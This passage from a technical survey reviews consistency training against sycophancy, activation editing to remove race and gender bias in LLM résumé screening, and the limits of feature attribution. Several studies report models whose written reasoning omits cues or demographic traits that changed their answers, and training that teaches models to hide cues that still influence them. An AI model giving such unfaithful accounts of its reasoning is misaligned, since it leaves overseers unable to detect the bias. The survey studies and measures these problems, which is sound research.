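| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training also reduced the effect of cues it did not include, but by less. The effect fell by 86% for the trained cue and by an average of 37% for the others. The control accounts for 5 of the 16 points in that average reduction, so about a third of the improvement came from further training on the model's own text rather than from the cue. Using a single wording of the training cue lowered the average reduction on untrained cues to 20%.

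Consistency training did not make the model less sensitive to the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt has no separate piece of text to ignore. The training also did not make answers more stable when GPT-4 reworded the questions. Accuracy on clean questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but it fell as much in the control. On tasks where the model was supposed to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, a sign that the model had also become more likely to ignore users when it should follow them.

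The training reduced the number of misleading explanations but did not make the model mention cues more often. On one set of exam questions, the share of answers with biased but coherent reasoning fell from 27.2% to 15.1%. An example of such reasoning is the argument that a falling stock of capital goods promotes growth because firms must be buying better technology. In a check of answers that followed a suggestion, the model mentioned the suggestion in 4% of them before training and in none afterwards.

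### Matching activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared two ways of training a model to ignore a cue in the prompt. One trains the model to give the same outputs with and without the cue. The other trains it to have the same activations, since a model that processes the prompt the same way in both cases should also give the same answers. Sycophancy here means picking a wrong answer because the user prefers it.

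The first experiment involved no training. The researchers saved Gemma 2 2B's activations on the clean prompt and inserted them while the model read the prompt with the cue. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the inserted activations. The figure could not go much higher than 87%, because the model gets 61% of clean questions right and so picks each of the three wrong options about 13% of the time on average.

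In actual use there is no clean prompt to copy from, so the training has to build the match into the weights. Its loss is the average over layers l and token positions t of

‖hₗₜ(prompt with cue) − h⁰ₗₜ(clean prompt)‖²,

where h⁰ is the original model. The positions cover only the ending that both prompts share, because matching every position made training unstable.

The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested wrong answer. The last column uses accuracy on clean questions to estimate how often a model would avoid that answer if it ignored the suggestion, assuming the suggested option was chosen at random from the wrong ones.

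| Model | No training | Outputs matched | Activations matched | Estimate for no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 97% |

Neither matching outputs nor matching activations was clearly better on the Gemma models, and the cues still influenced answers considerably after either one. On Gemini, matching activations made almost no difference to the cues' influence and lowered accuracy on clean questions from 90.3% to 87.8%. The two methods also changed the network differently. In Gemma 3 4B, matching outputs moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, so the model learned to give similar answers from less similar activations.

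Irpan and colleagues tested new questions but the same kind of cue, so their results don't show whether either method carries over to other cues. They also ran Gemini without written reasoning. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on held-out cues in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Matching attention weights, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones, reduced the biased reasoning rate on the held-out tests to 1.9% of its original value, averaged over five open models. Matching activations inside another part of each layer reduced it to 19%. Both did better than matching outputs. The 1.9% average needs some caution, because a model that avoids suggested answers has a negative biased reasoning rate, and positive and negative values can cancel.

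### Race and gender in hiring decisions

The simplest way to make a language model ignore a cue is to instruct it to do so. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested this on models that screen job applicants. The models received the same résumés under names associated with Black or white and male or female applicants, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate.

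The instructions worked when the prompt described the task only briefly, and interview rates for the groups were almost equal. They stopped working when the prompt also contained realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and white applicants grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the gaps favoured Black and female applicants, even after Karvonen and Marks removed the company's statements about diversity.

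Asking these three commercial models to reason before deciding eliminated the gap, but a gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. For that test, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a reason for decisions in the models' reasoning. In a separate test of Claude 4 Sonnet's trained reasoning, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but this never appeared in its reasoning.

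Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. At each layer, they computed the average activations for two groups on a set of artificial examples, took the difference, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a unit vector u. The edit changes an activation vector v to

v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average values of v·u. If those averages are 3 and 1, every activation gets the value 2 along u. The edit does this for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

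This method is related to the linear erasure described earlier, but it lacks LEACE's guarantee because dividing by the standard deviations generally leaves some difference between the groups' averages. The evidence for it is the change in decisions, where the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. Accuracy on general exam questions fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

When the résumés had no names but listed membership in a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges, a gap that deleting names would not have prevented. The edit also greatly reduced this proxy effect, although Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using examples that did not involve colleges.

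The edited models received the same instructions as the others, so the experiment compares instructions alone with instructions plus editing. It also measures average gaps. If changing a name turned ten rejections into interviews and ten interviews into rejections, the gap would be zero even though 20 decisions would have changed. Editing requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models don't have, but they can test their instructions by swapping the names in realistic prompts.

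### Ignoring a cue and disclosing it

Training can aim to stop a cue from affecting the answer or to have the effect mentioned in the reasoning. Training a model to match a whole saved response can work against the second aim, because the saved response comes from a prompt without the cue and never mentions it. The loss therefore penalises any mention of the cue as well as any change in the answer.

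Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, propose a reward that depends only on the answer. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. If p is the share of answers that follow the cue when it is present and p₀ is the share that give the same option when it is absent, each answer with the cue receives the reward

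−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.40 and p₀ = 0.05, an answer that follows the cue gets −0.21 and any other answer gets +0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as p approaches p₀. Nothing in the formula depends on what the reasoning mentions.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, using either output matching or an answer-based reward. They then tested the models on that cue and five others. On the trained cue, output matching reduced switches to the cued option more than the reward did. On the other cues, both methods helped Llama about equally, but only the reward helped GPT-OSS-20B on average. Output matching made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to follow a wrong answer already placed in its own turn.

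Among answers that still switched to the cued option, matching outputs substantially lowered both models' mention rates on trained and untrained cues. The answer-based reward lowered GPT-OSS-20B's mention rate on the trained cue but caused no significant fall on any untrained cue. Imran and colleagues conclude that matching outputs teaches models to hide cues that still influence them.

Chance could explain part of the fall in the mention rate. The test questions were hard, and accuracy on them stayed below 25%, so many answer switches probably had nothing to do with the cue. Suppose the cue causes 30 switches, and the model mentions it in 60% of them, while another 10 switches happen by chance, with no mention. The mention rate is 18/40, or 45%. If training removes 25 of the switches caused by the cue, the rate falls to 3/15, or 20%, even though the model still mentions the cue in 60% of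 the switches it causes. This explanation is less plausible for GPT-OSS-20B on untrained cues, where mentions fell but switches did not. The effect therefore looks real, at least in two small models on multiple-choice questions.

A simple calculation shows what each kind of training would leave a reader able to conclude. Let q be the share of answers that a cue changes and r the mention rate for those answers, and suppose the reasoning never mentions the cue otherwise. If the reasoning is silent, the probability that the cue changed the answer anyway is

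q(1 − r)/(1 − qr).

The values of q and r in the table are invented for illustration.

| Training | Answers changed, q | Mention rate, r | Changed, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 11.4% |
| Ignore the cue, mentions unaffected | 5% | 70% | 1.6% |
| Ignore the cue, mentions suppressed | 5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Disclose the cue | 30% | 95% | 2.1% |

If a model has been successfully trained to ignore a cue, a reader can trust most of its answers without checking for the cue. But if the training also made the model stop mentioning the cue, the reader can't find the answers that still depend on it. For a cue that the training didn't cover, a missing mention is then weaker evidence than before that the cue had no effect. If a model has been trained to disclose the cue, nearly a third of its answers still depend on it, but the reader can identify most of them and ask again without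 the cue. In hiring, disclosure helps the applicant only if someone reads the model's reasoning and acts on it.

Imran and colleagues suggest extending their method with a reward for mentioning the cue, but they did not test this. Such a reward could teach a model to mention every cue it notices, even those that didn't affect its answer. A mention would then show only that the cue was in the prompt, which the reader could already see. A test of this training would therefore have to compare how often the model mentions the cue when it changes the answer and when it doesn't.

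## What insensitive models add to attribution-based explanations

An attribution describes an existing network, while reducing a network's dependence on a feature produces a new one. Whether the new network helps anyone understand a prediction depends partly on what attributions leave unexplained.

### Questions that some attributions cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a family of attribution methods can do no better than guessing at some simple questions about a network. The family contains every method with these two properties:

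- Completeness: as described earlier, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which here can also be an average over many inputs.
- Linearity: if f is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The questions are about what happens to the output when one input moves by up to δ from its current value. They include whether the output changes at all, which is what someone checking for a shortcut wants to know, and whether it rises or falls.

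A model f with a single input shows the difficulty. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2, completeness requires the input's score to be f(2) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(2) | Score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f(x) = x² − 2x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| f(x) = 2x − x² | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Someone who sees only the score of 0 cannot tell whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Models that behave identically near x = 2 can also get different scores, because they may differ at x = 0. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs, and some of these networks depend on only one input.

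The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the interval extending δ on either side of x, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Large enough networks with the activation function max(0, z) meet the second assumption. Under these conditions, any rule that uses the score to decide whether a network depends on the input does no better in the worst case than a coin flip, because its lowest true positive rate over models that depend on the input is no higher than its highest false positive rate over models that don't.

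This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images. The image tests scored single pixels, which rarely matter on their own, so they provide little evidence about an attribution that covers a whole hospital tag.

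The theorem also doesn't address how the output would change if the feature took its baseline value, which people often ask about shortcuts. For a sum of single-input functions and a single baseline input, the score equals that change. When inputs interact, the two can differ. In the earlier example f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₂ a score of 0, but setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

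Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the network directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L times the input, and it differs from its original value by ε at some point in an interval of length δ. It must then also differ from that value within a distance of ε/L on either side of the point, so a random query detects the change with probability 2ε/(Lδ), or half that if the point is at the end of the interval. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the probability is 0.4, and five queries detect the change 92% of the time. Testing ten pixels jointly takes about 20,000 queries. The calculation requires a known L, and ordinary networks seldom have a useful one, so these tests are more conclusive on a network built with a Lipschitz bound.

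*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are collinear, meaning that some are linearly predictable from others. In the two-input example, models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit the training data equally well, but a faithful ranking puts a different input first for each model. Using the same ranking for both would be wrong about at least one of them, unless it tied the two inputs. Retraining a network may therefore change its attributions without changing its accuracy.

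### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which the person reading the attributions does not know what the shortcut is. The experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, with a shortcut planted in one class: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time. For clean networks, the figure had to be below 10%.

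The table compares gradient maps for the hospital tag, using a measure of visual similarity. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network with tag present, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Clean network with tag present, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
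| Shortcut network and clean network, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Someone who suspects that a network relies on the tag can choose an image that contains it and check whether the attribution map highlights it. However, the clean network's map also highlights the tag, and on the dog photographs it resembles the tag more than the shortcut network's map does. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the attribution methods, even for someone who knew about it.

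Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that the maps give no clear warning when the tag is absent. The figures are weak evidence for this, because a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 means the two networks' maps looked rather different. But someone inspecting a single network has no clean network to compare it with and couldn't tell which differences matter.

The paper's study of 200 people is more convincing. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some had been warned about possible shortcuts. One of the explanations tested was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that someone defines in advance with example images. The table gives median ratings.

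| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The SmoothGrad maps made people a little more doubtful about the shortcut network, but their rating of 3 was only the middle of the scale. Only people who were warned and used TCAV rejected the network.

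### Whether the maps help people judge predictions

A person may also use an attribution to decide whether to accept a particular prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most people also saw one kind of explanation. One kind, Extremal Perturbation, searches for the small regions that keep the classifier's confidence highest. Another, the salient-object map, comes from a separate network that highlights the most noticeable object without using any information about the classifier. The researchers had altered some of the test images to mislead the classifier.

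| Explanation | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The results on unaltered ImageNet photographs were more favourable to attributions. A fixed confidence threshold alone was correct in 80.8% of decisions, people with only the confidence score were correct in 84.8%, and people with heatmaps were correct in up to 88.8%. On unaltered dog photographs, the threshold alone was correct in 81.1% of decisions, and people with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse.

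Part of the benefit may not come from explaining the classifier. In their results for all ImageNet images, Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference between the salient-object map and the two attribution methods. They also measured the maps' plausibility by how well they matched boxes drawn around the objects, and this correlated with people's accuracy at 0.22 at most. Their separate test with machine learning experts favoured similar training images over Grad-CAM, but it had only 11 participants. People didn't have to find a shortcut in any of these tests, so the results are evidence about accepting predictions rather than inspecting a network.

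### Finding a shortcut and training it away

Repair is the clearest case in which training adds something to an attribution, because an attribution alone does not change the network's behaviour. For example, when an attribution highlights a hospital tag, someone who decides that the tag should not matter can mark it in masks and retrain the network.

Repair can address only the shortcuts that people find, and the study by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that they will miss many. The model can also shift its reliance to a proxy that nobody marked, as in the earlier example with a copy of the shortcut.

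If the shortcuts act separately, removing only some of them can still be worthwhile because it prevents the errors those shortcuts cause. False alarms from an attribution map are also fairly harmless, since training a network to ignore a tag it doesn't use takes computing time but need not reduce accuracy. Masking a core feature by mistake does real damage, so attribution alone isn't enough to decide which features should matter.

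One reason people miss shortcuts is that the shortcut may be absent from the image they are examining. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for it in the training images instead. For a given test image, their method works as follows:

1. For the test image and for each training image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights.
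2. Score each training image by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the test image's gradient. A positive score means that a small training step on that image should lower the loss on the test image.
3. Differentiate the score with respect to the pixels of the training image.

The resulting map shows which parts of a training image contribute most to its influence on the test image. Bacha and George tested these maps on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images. They kept some of the training image's pixels, replaced the rest with an average value and took one training step. Keeping the highest-scoring 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70%.

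They then added a red square to every training photograph of a sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. On photographs without the square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in one such photograph, which did not explain the mistake. The most influential training images included sheep with the square, and the new map highlighted the square.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Grad-CAM, which was given only an image without the square. Grad-CAM might also have found the square if it had been applied to the training photographs of sheep. But the new method selects which training images to inspect, which is useful when there are thousands. It has so far been tested on a conspicuous planted square, and a person still has to recognise that the highlighted region is irrelevant.

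### Comparing a network with a twin

A person can also keep the original network and train a twin to ignore the feature. In the two-input example, the original has weights (1, 1) and the twin has (2, 0). At x = (1, −1), where the right answer is 2, different methods give different information:

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did each input contribute? | Integrated Gradients on the original, baseline (0, 0) | 1 and −1 |
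| What does the original output without the shortcut? | Set x₂ to 0 | 1 |
| What does a network trained to ignore the shortcut output? | Twin | 2 |

The original's output is 0, and the attribution correctly shows that x₂ lowered it by 1. The twin adds the answer 2, which removing x₂ from the original cannot produce because the original never learned to give x₁ its full weight.

The twin's high accuracy shows that the task can be done without the shortcut, but it is not evidence of whether the original uses the shortcut. If the original had been (2, 0) and had never used the shortcut, the twin would have had the same weights and the same accuracy. Remove-and-retrain tests have the same limitation.

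Disagreement between the two networks is more informative, but it has other causes. Networks trained from different random starting points disagree on some inputs anyway, and the penalty may have damaged what the twin learned from the core features. A fair comparison therefore needs several ordinary networks and several twins. If ordinary networks disagree with each other on 6% of images and with the twins on 8%, most of the disagreement with the twins could be the usual variation. Agreement proves little either, since the (1, 1) model and its twin agree on every training example.

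Changing a feature in the original network's input directly measures how much the network depends on it. For an internal property, amnesic probing can do the same by editing the network's activations. If dependence is the only question, these tests are better than training an insensitive twin and take less compute. The twin is useful for deciding whether to replace the original, because it shows how accurate a network that doesn't use the feature would be. It also works on intact images, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs that changing a feature can create.

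Comparing many such networks can reveal more than comparing a single pair. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded to Adebayo and colleagues by training 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without. They then trained a classifier to tell from an attribution map which kind of network had produced it, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the remaining 30 of each for testing. When the shortcut was a small square and the maps came from Integrated Gradients, the classifier was 80% accurate on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, and 100% accurate on a collection of three-dimensional shapes.

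On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right every time, even for images that lacked the square and belonged to classes that never appeared with it. Cardozo and colleagues report that a person would see no obvious sign of the shortcut in these maps, so the maps contain information about it that people cannot use. But the classifier was trained on maps from networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect. Whoever created those networks had to know the shortcut already, and could have tested for it directly. The experiment does not show that the classifier would recognise a shortcut that was absent from its training.

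### Networks with known answers

Testing an attribution method is difficult when nobody knows which features the network uses. Networks trained to use or ignore a particular feature can provide known answers to check the method against. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, June 2026) uses this idea to test methods for explaining networks that take both an image and a question as input.

Belsare and colleagues trained the same architecture on two sets of questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. In the first set, some red squares lie elsewhere, so the network has to take positions into account. In the second, every red square is to the left of the circle, so counting all the red squares always gives the right answer. The network trained on the second set reached 100% accuracy on data of that kind but 49% on data like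 the first set. When questions had two reference objects, its accuracy fell to 8% on one difficult question type but stayed at 100% on questions that did not involve position. These results are consistent with the network counting matching objects and ignoring where they are.

A good explanation should differ between the network trained to use positions and the one trained on the trap. Belsare and colleagues measured how much of the attribution from two methods fell on the objects that determine the right answer. For MultiViz, a gradient-based method, the share was about 44% for both networks. For MultiSHAP, which is based on Shapley values, it was 61.6% for the first network and 68.9% for the second. Belsare and colleagues conclude that neither method exposes the shortcut.

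For MultiSHAP, this conclusion is doubtful. On the trap images, all the red squares belong to the objects that determine the answer, so a perfect explanation of the counting network would also score high. The paper also criticises MultiSHAP for highlighting red squares in the wrong place, but a network that checks positions must examine those squares to exclude them. The paper's claim that the other objects have no causal effect on the answer is too strong. Deleting a green triangle to the left of the circle leaves the count unchanged, but turning it into a red square raises the count by one.

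A similar problem arises with EMAP, which estimates how much of a prediction comes from combining the image with the question. It attributed about 60% of the trap network's predictive power to the combination. Belsare and colleagues treat this as an error, but even counting red squares requires matching words in the question with objects in the image.

The deeper weakness is that the known answers are partly inferred. The drop to 49% is good evidence that one network ignores positions, but high accuracy doesn't prove that the other reasons exactly as intended. Some designs avoid this uncertainty. A model that averages its predictions over all values of a feature cannot depend on that feature, so any nonzero score for it is wrong if the score is meant to measure dependence. In the earlier example, where f ignores x₂ but x₂ always equals x₁, the version of SHAP that gives x₂ a score of ¼ would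 fail this test. Passing the test on a simple model doesn't guarantee success on a large network, but a method that fails it is hard to trust in more complex cases.

### Training for cleaner attributions

Gradient maps of ordinary networks often look noisy, with many small scores scattered over the background. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, train the network so that these scores shrink. At each step, the method finds the inputs with the smallest gradients and replaces them, in images with random values, to give an altered input x̃. The loss is

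ℓ(f(x), y) + λ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)),

where KL measures how much the class probabilities for x and x̃ differ. The second term teaches the network to give the same answer without the inputs it was already using least. Nobody has to provide masks.

Ismail and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, FEVER (checking claims against sources) and e-SNLI (comparing pairs of sentences). They removed the words with the highest gradient scores, or kept only those words, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. If the attribution is faithful, the probability should fall a lot when those words are removed and only a little when they alone are kept.

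| Test and training | Film reviews | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top words removed, ordinary training | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.117 |
| Top words removed, saliency guided | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.126 |
| Random words removed | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| Only top words kept, ordinary training | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.420 |
| Only top words kept, saliency guided | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.387 |
| Only random words kept | 0.294 | 0.003 | 0.366 |

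The improvement is clear on film reviews and small elsewhere. On FEVER and e-SNLI, keeping random words worked better than keeping the top words, even after saliency guided training. The comparison also favours this method because its network was trained on texts with low-scoring words replaced. Training is also slower, at about 155 minutes on CIFAR-10 based on the reported figures, compared with 47 for ordinary training.

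A more basic objection is that the network's own gradients determine which feature it learns to ignore. In the two-input example, suppose training has reached the weights (1.1, 0.9). The shortcut x₂ has the smaller gradient, so the method randomises x₂ and pushes the model towards (2, 0). From (0.9, 1.1), it randomises the core feature x₁ instead and pushes the model towards (0, 2). Both final models have clean, accurate attributions, but the second is wrong on every input it receives after deployment.

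Adversarial training on all inputs can have the same effect. Gong and colleagues showed that, for small input changes, it acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients, which favours using few inputs. Suppose the shortcut x₂ equals 1.25x₁ in the training data, so a model fits when w₁ + 1.25w₂ = 2. Light weight decay gives weights of about (0.78, 0.98). The weights with the smallest absolute sum are (0, 1.6), so adversarial training on both inputs puts all the attribution on the shortcut, only because its values are larger. Using a mask to restrict the changes to x₂ gives (2, 0).

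Penalties on the sensitivity of each layer's activations, such as the one in *DREG*, limit gradients in another way. Halving the sensitivity limits on two layers divides the network's limit by four. But if all the input gradients shrink in the same proportion, a map of relative scores doesn't change.

These methods also train a new network, so their explanations describe a different network from the one somebody may have wanted to understand. This matters for an audit of a network already in use, but much less if people will use the new one. In that case, smoothness is an advantage because it limits the error of predictions made from the gradient. If the second derivative with respect to an input never exceeds M in size, using the gradient to predict the effect of changing that input by d gives an error of at most ½Md². For d = 2, the error is at most 20 when M = 10 and at most 0.2 when M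 = 0.1.

Smoothness and insensitivity are separate properties, since a linear model has no curvature but can still depend strongly on the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues found that training could make attributions more plausible while barely changing the network's behaviour. Someone who wants both a readable attribution map and a network that ignores the shortcut therefore has to specify the shortcut during training, then test the finished network by changing the shortcut in its inputs.
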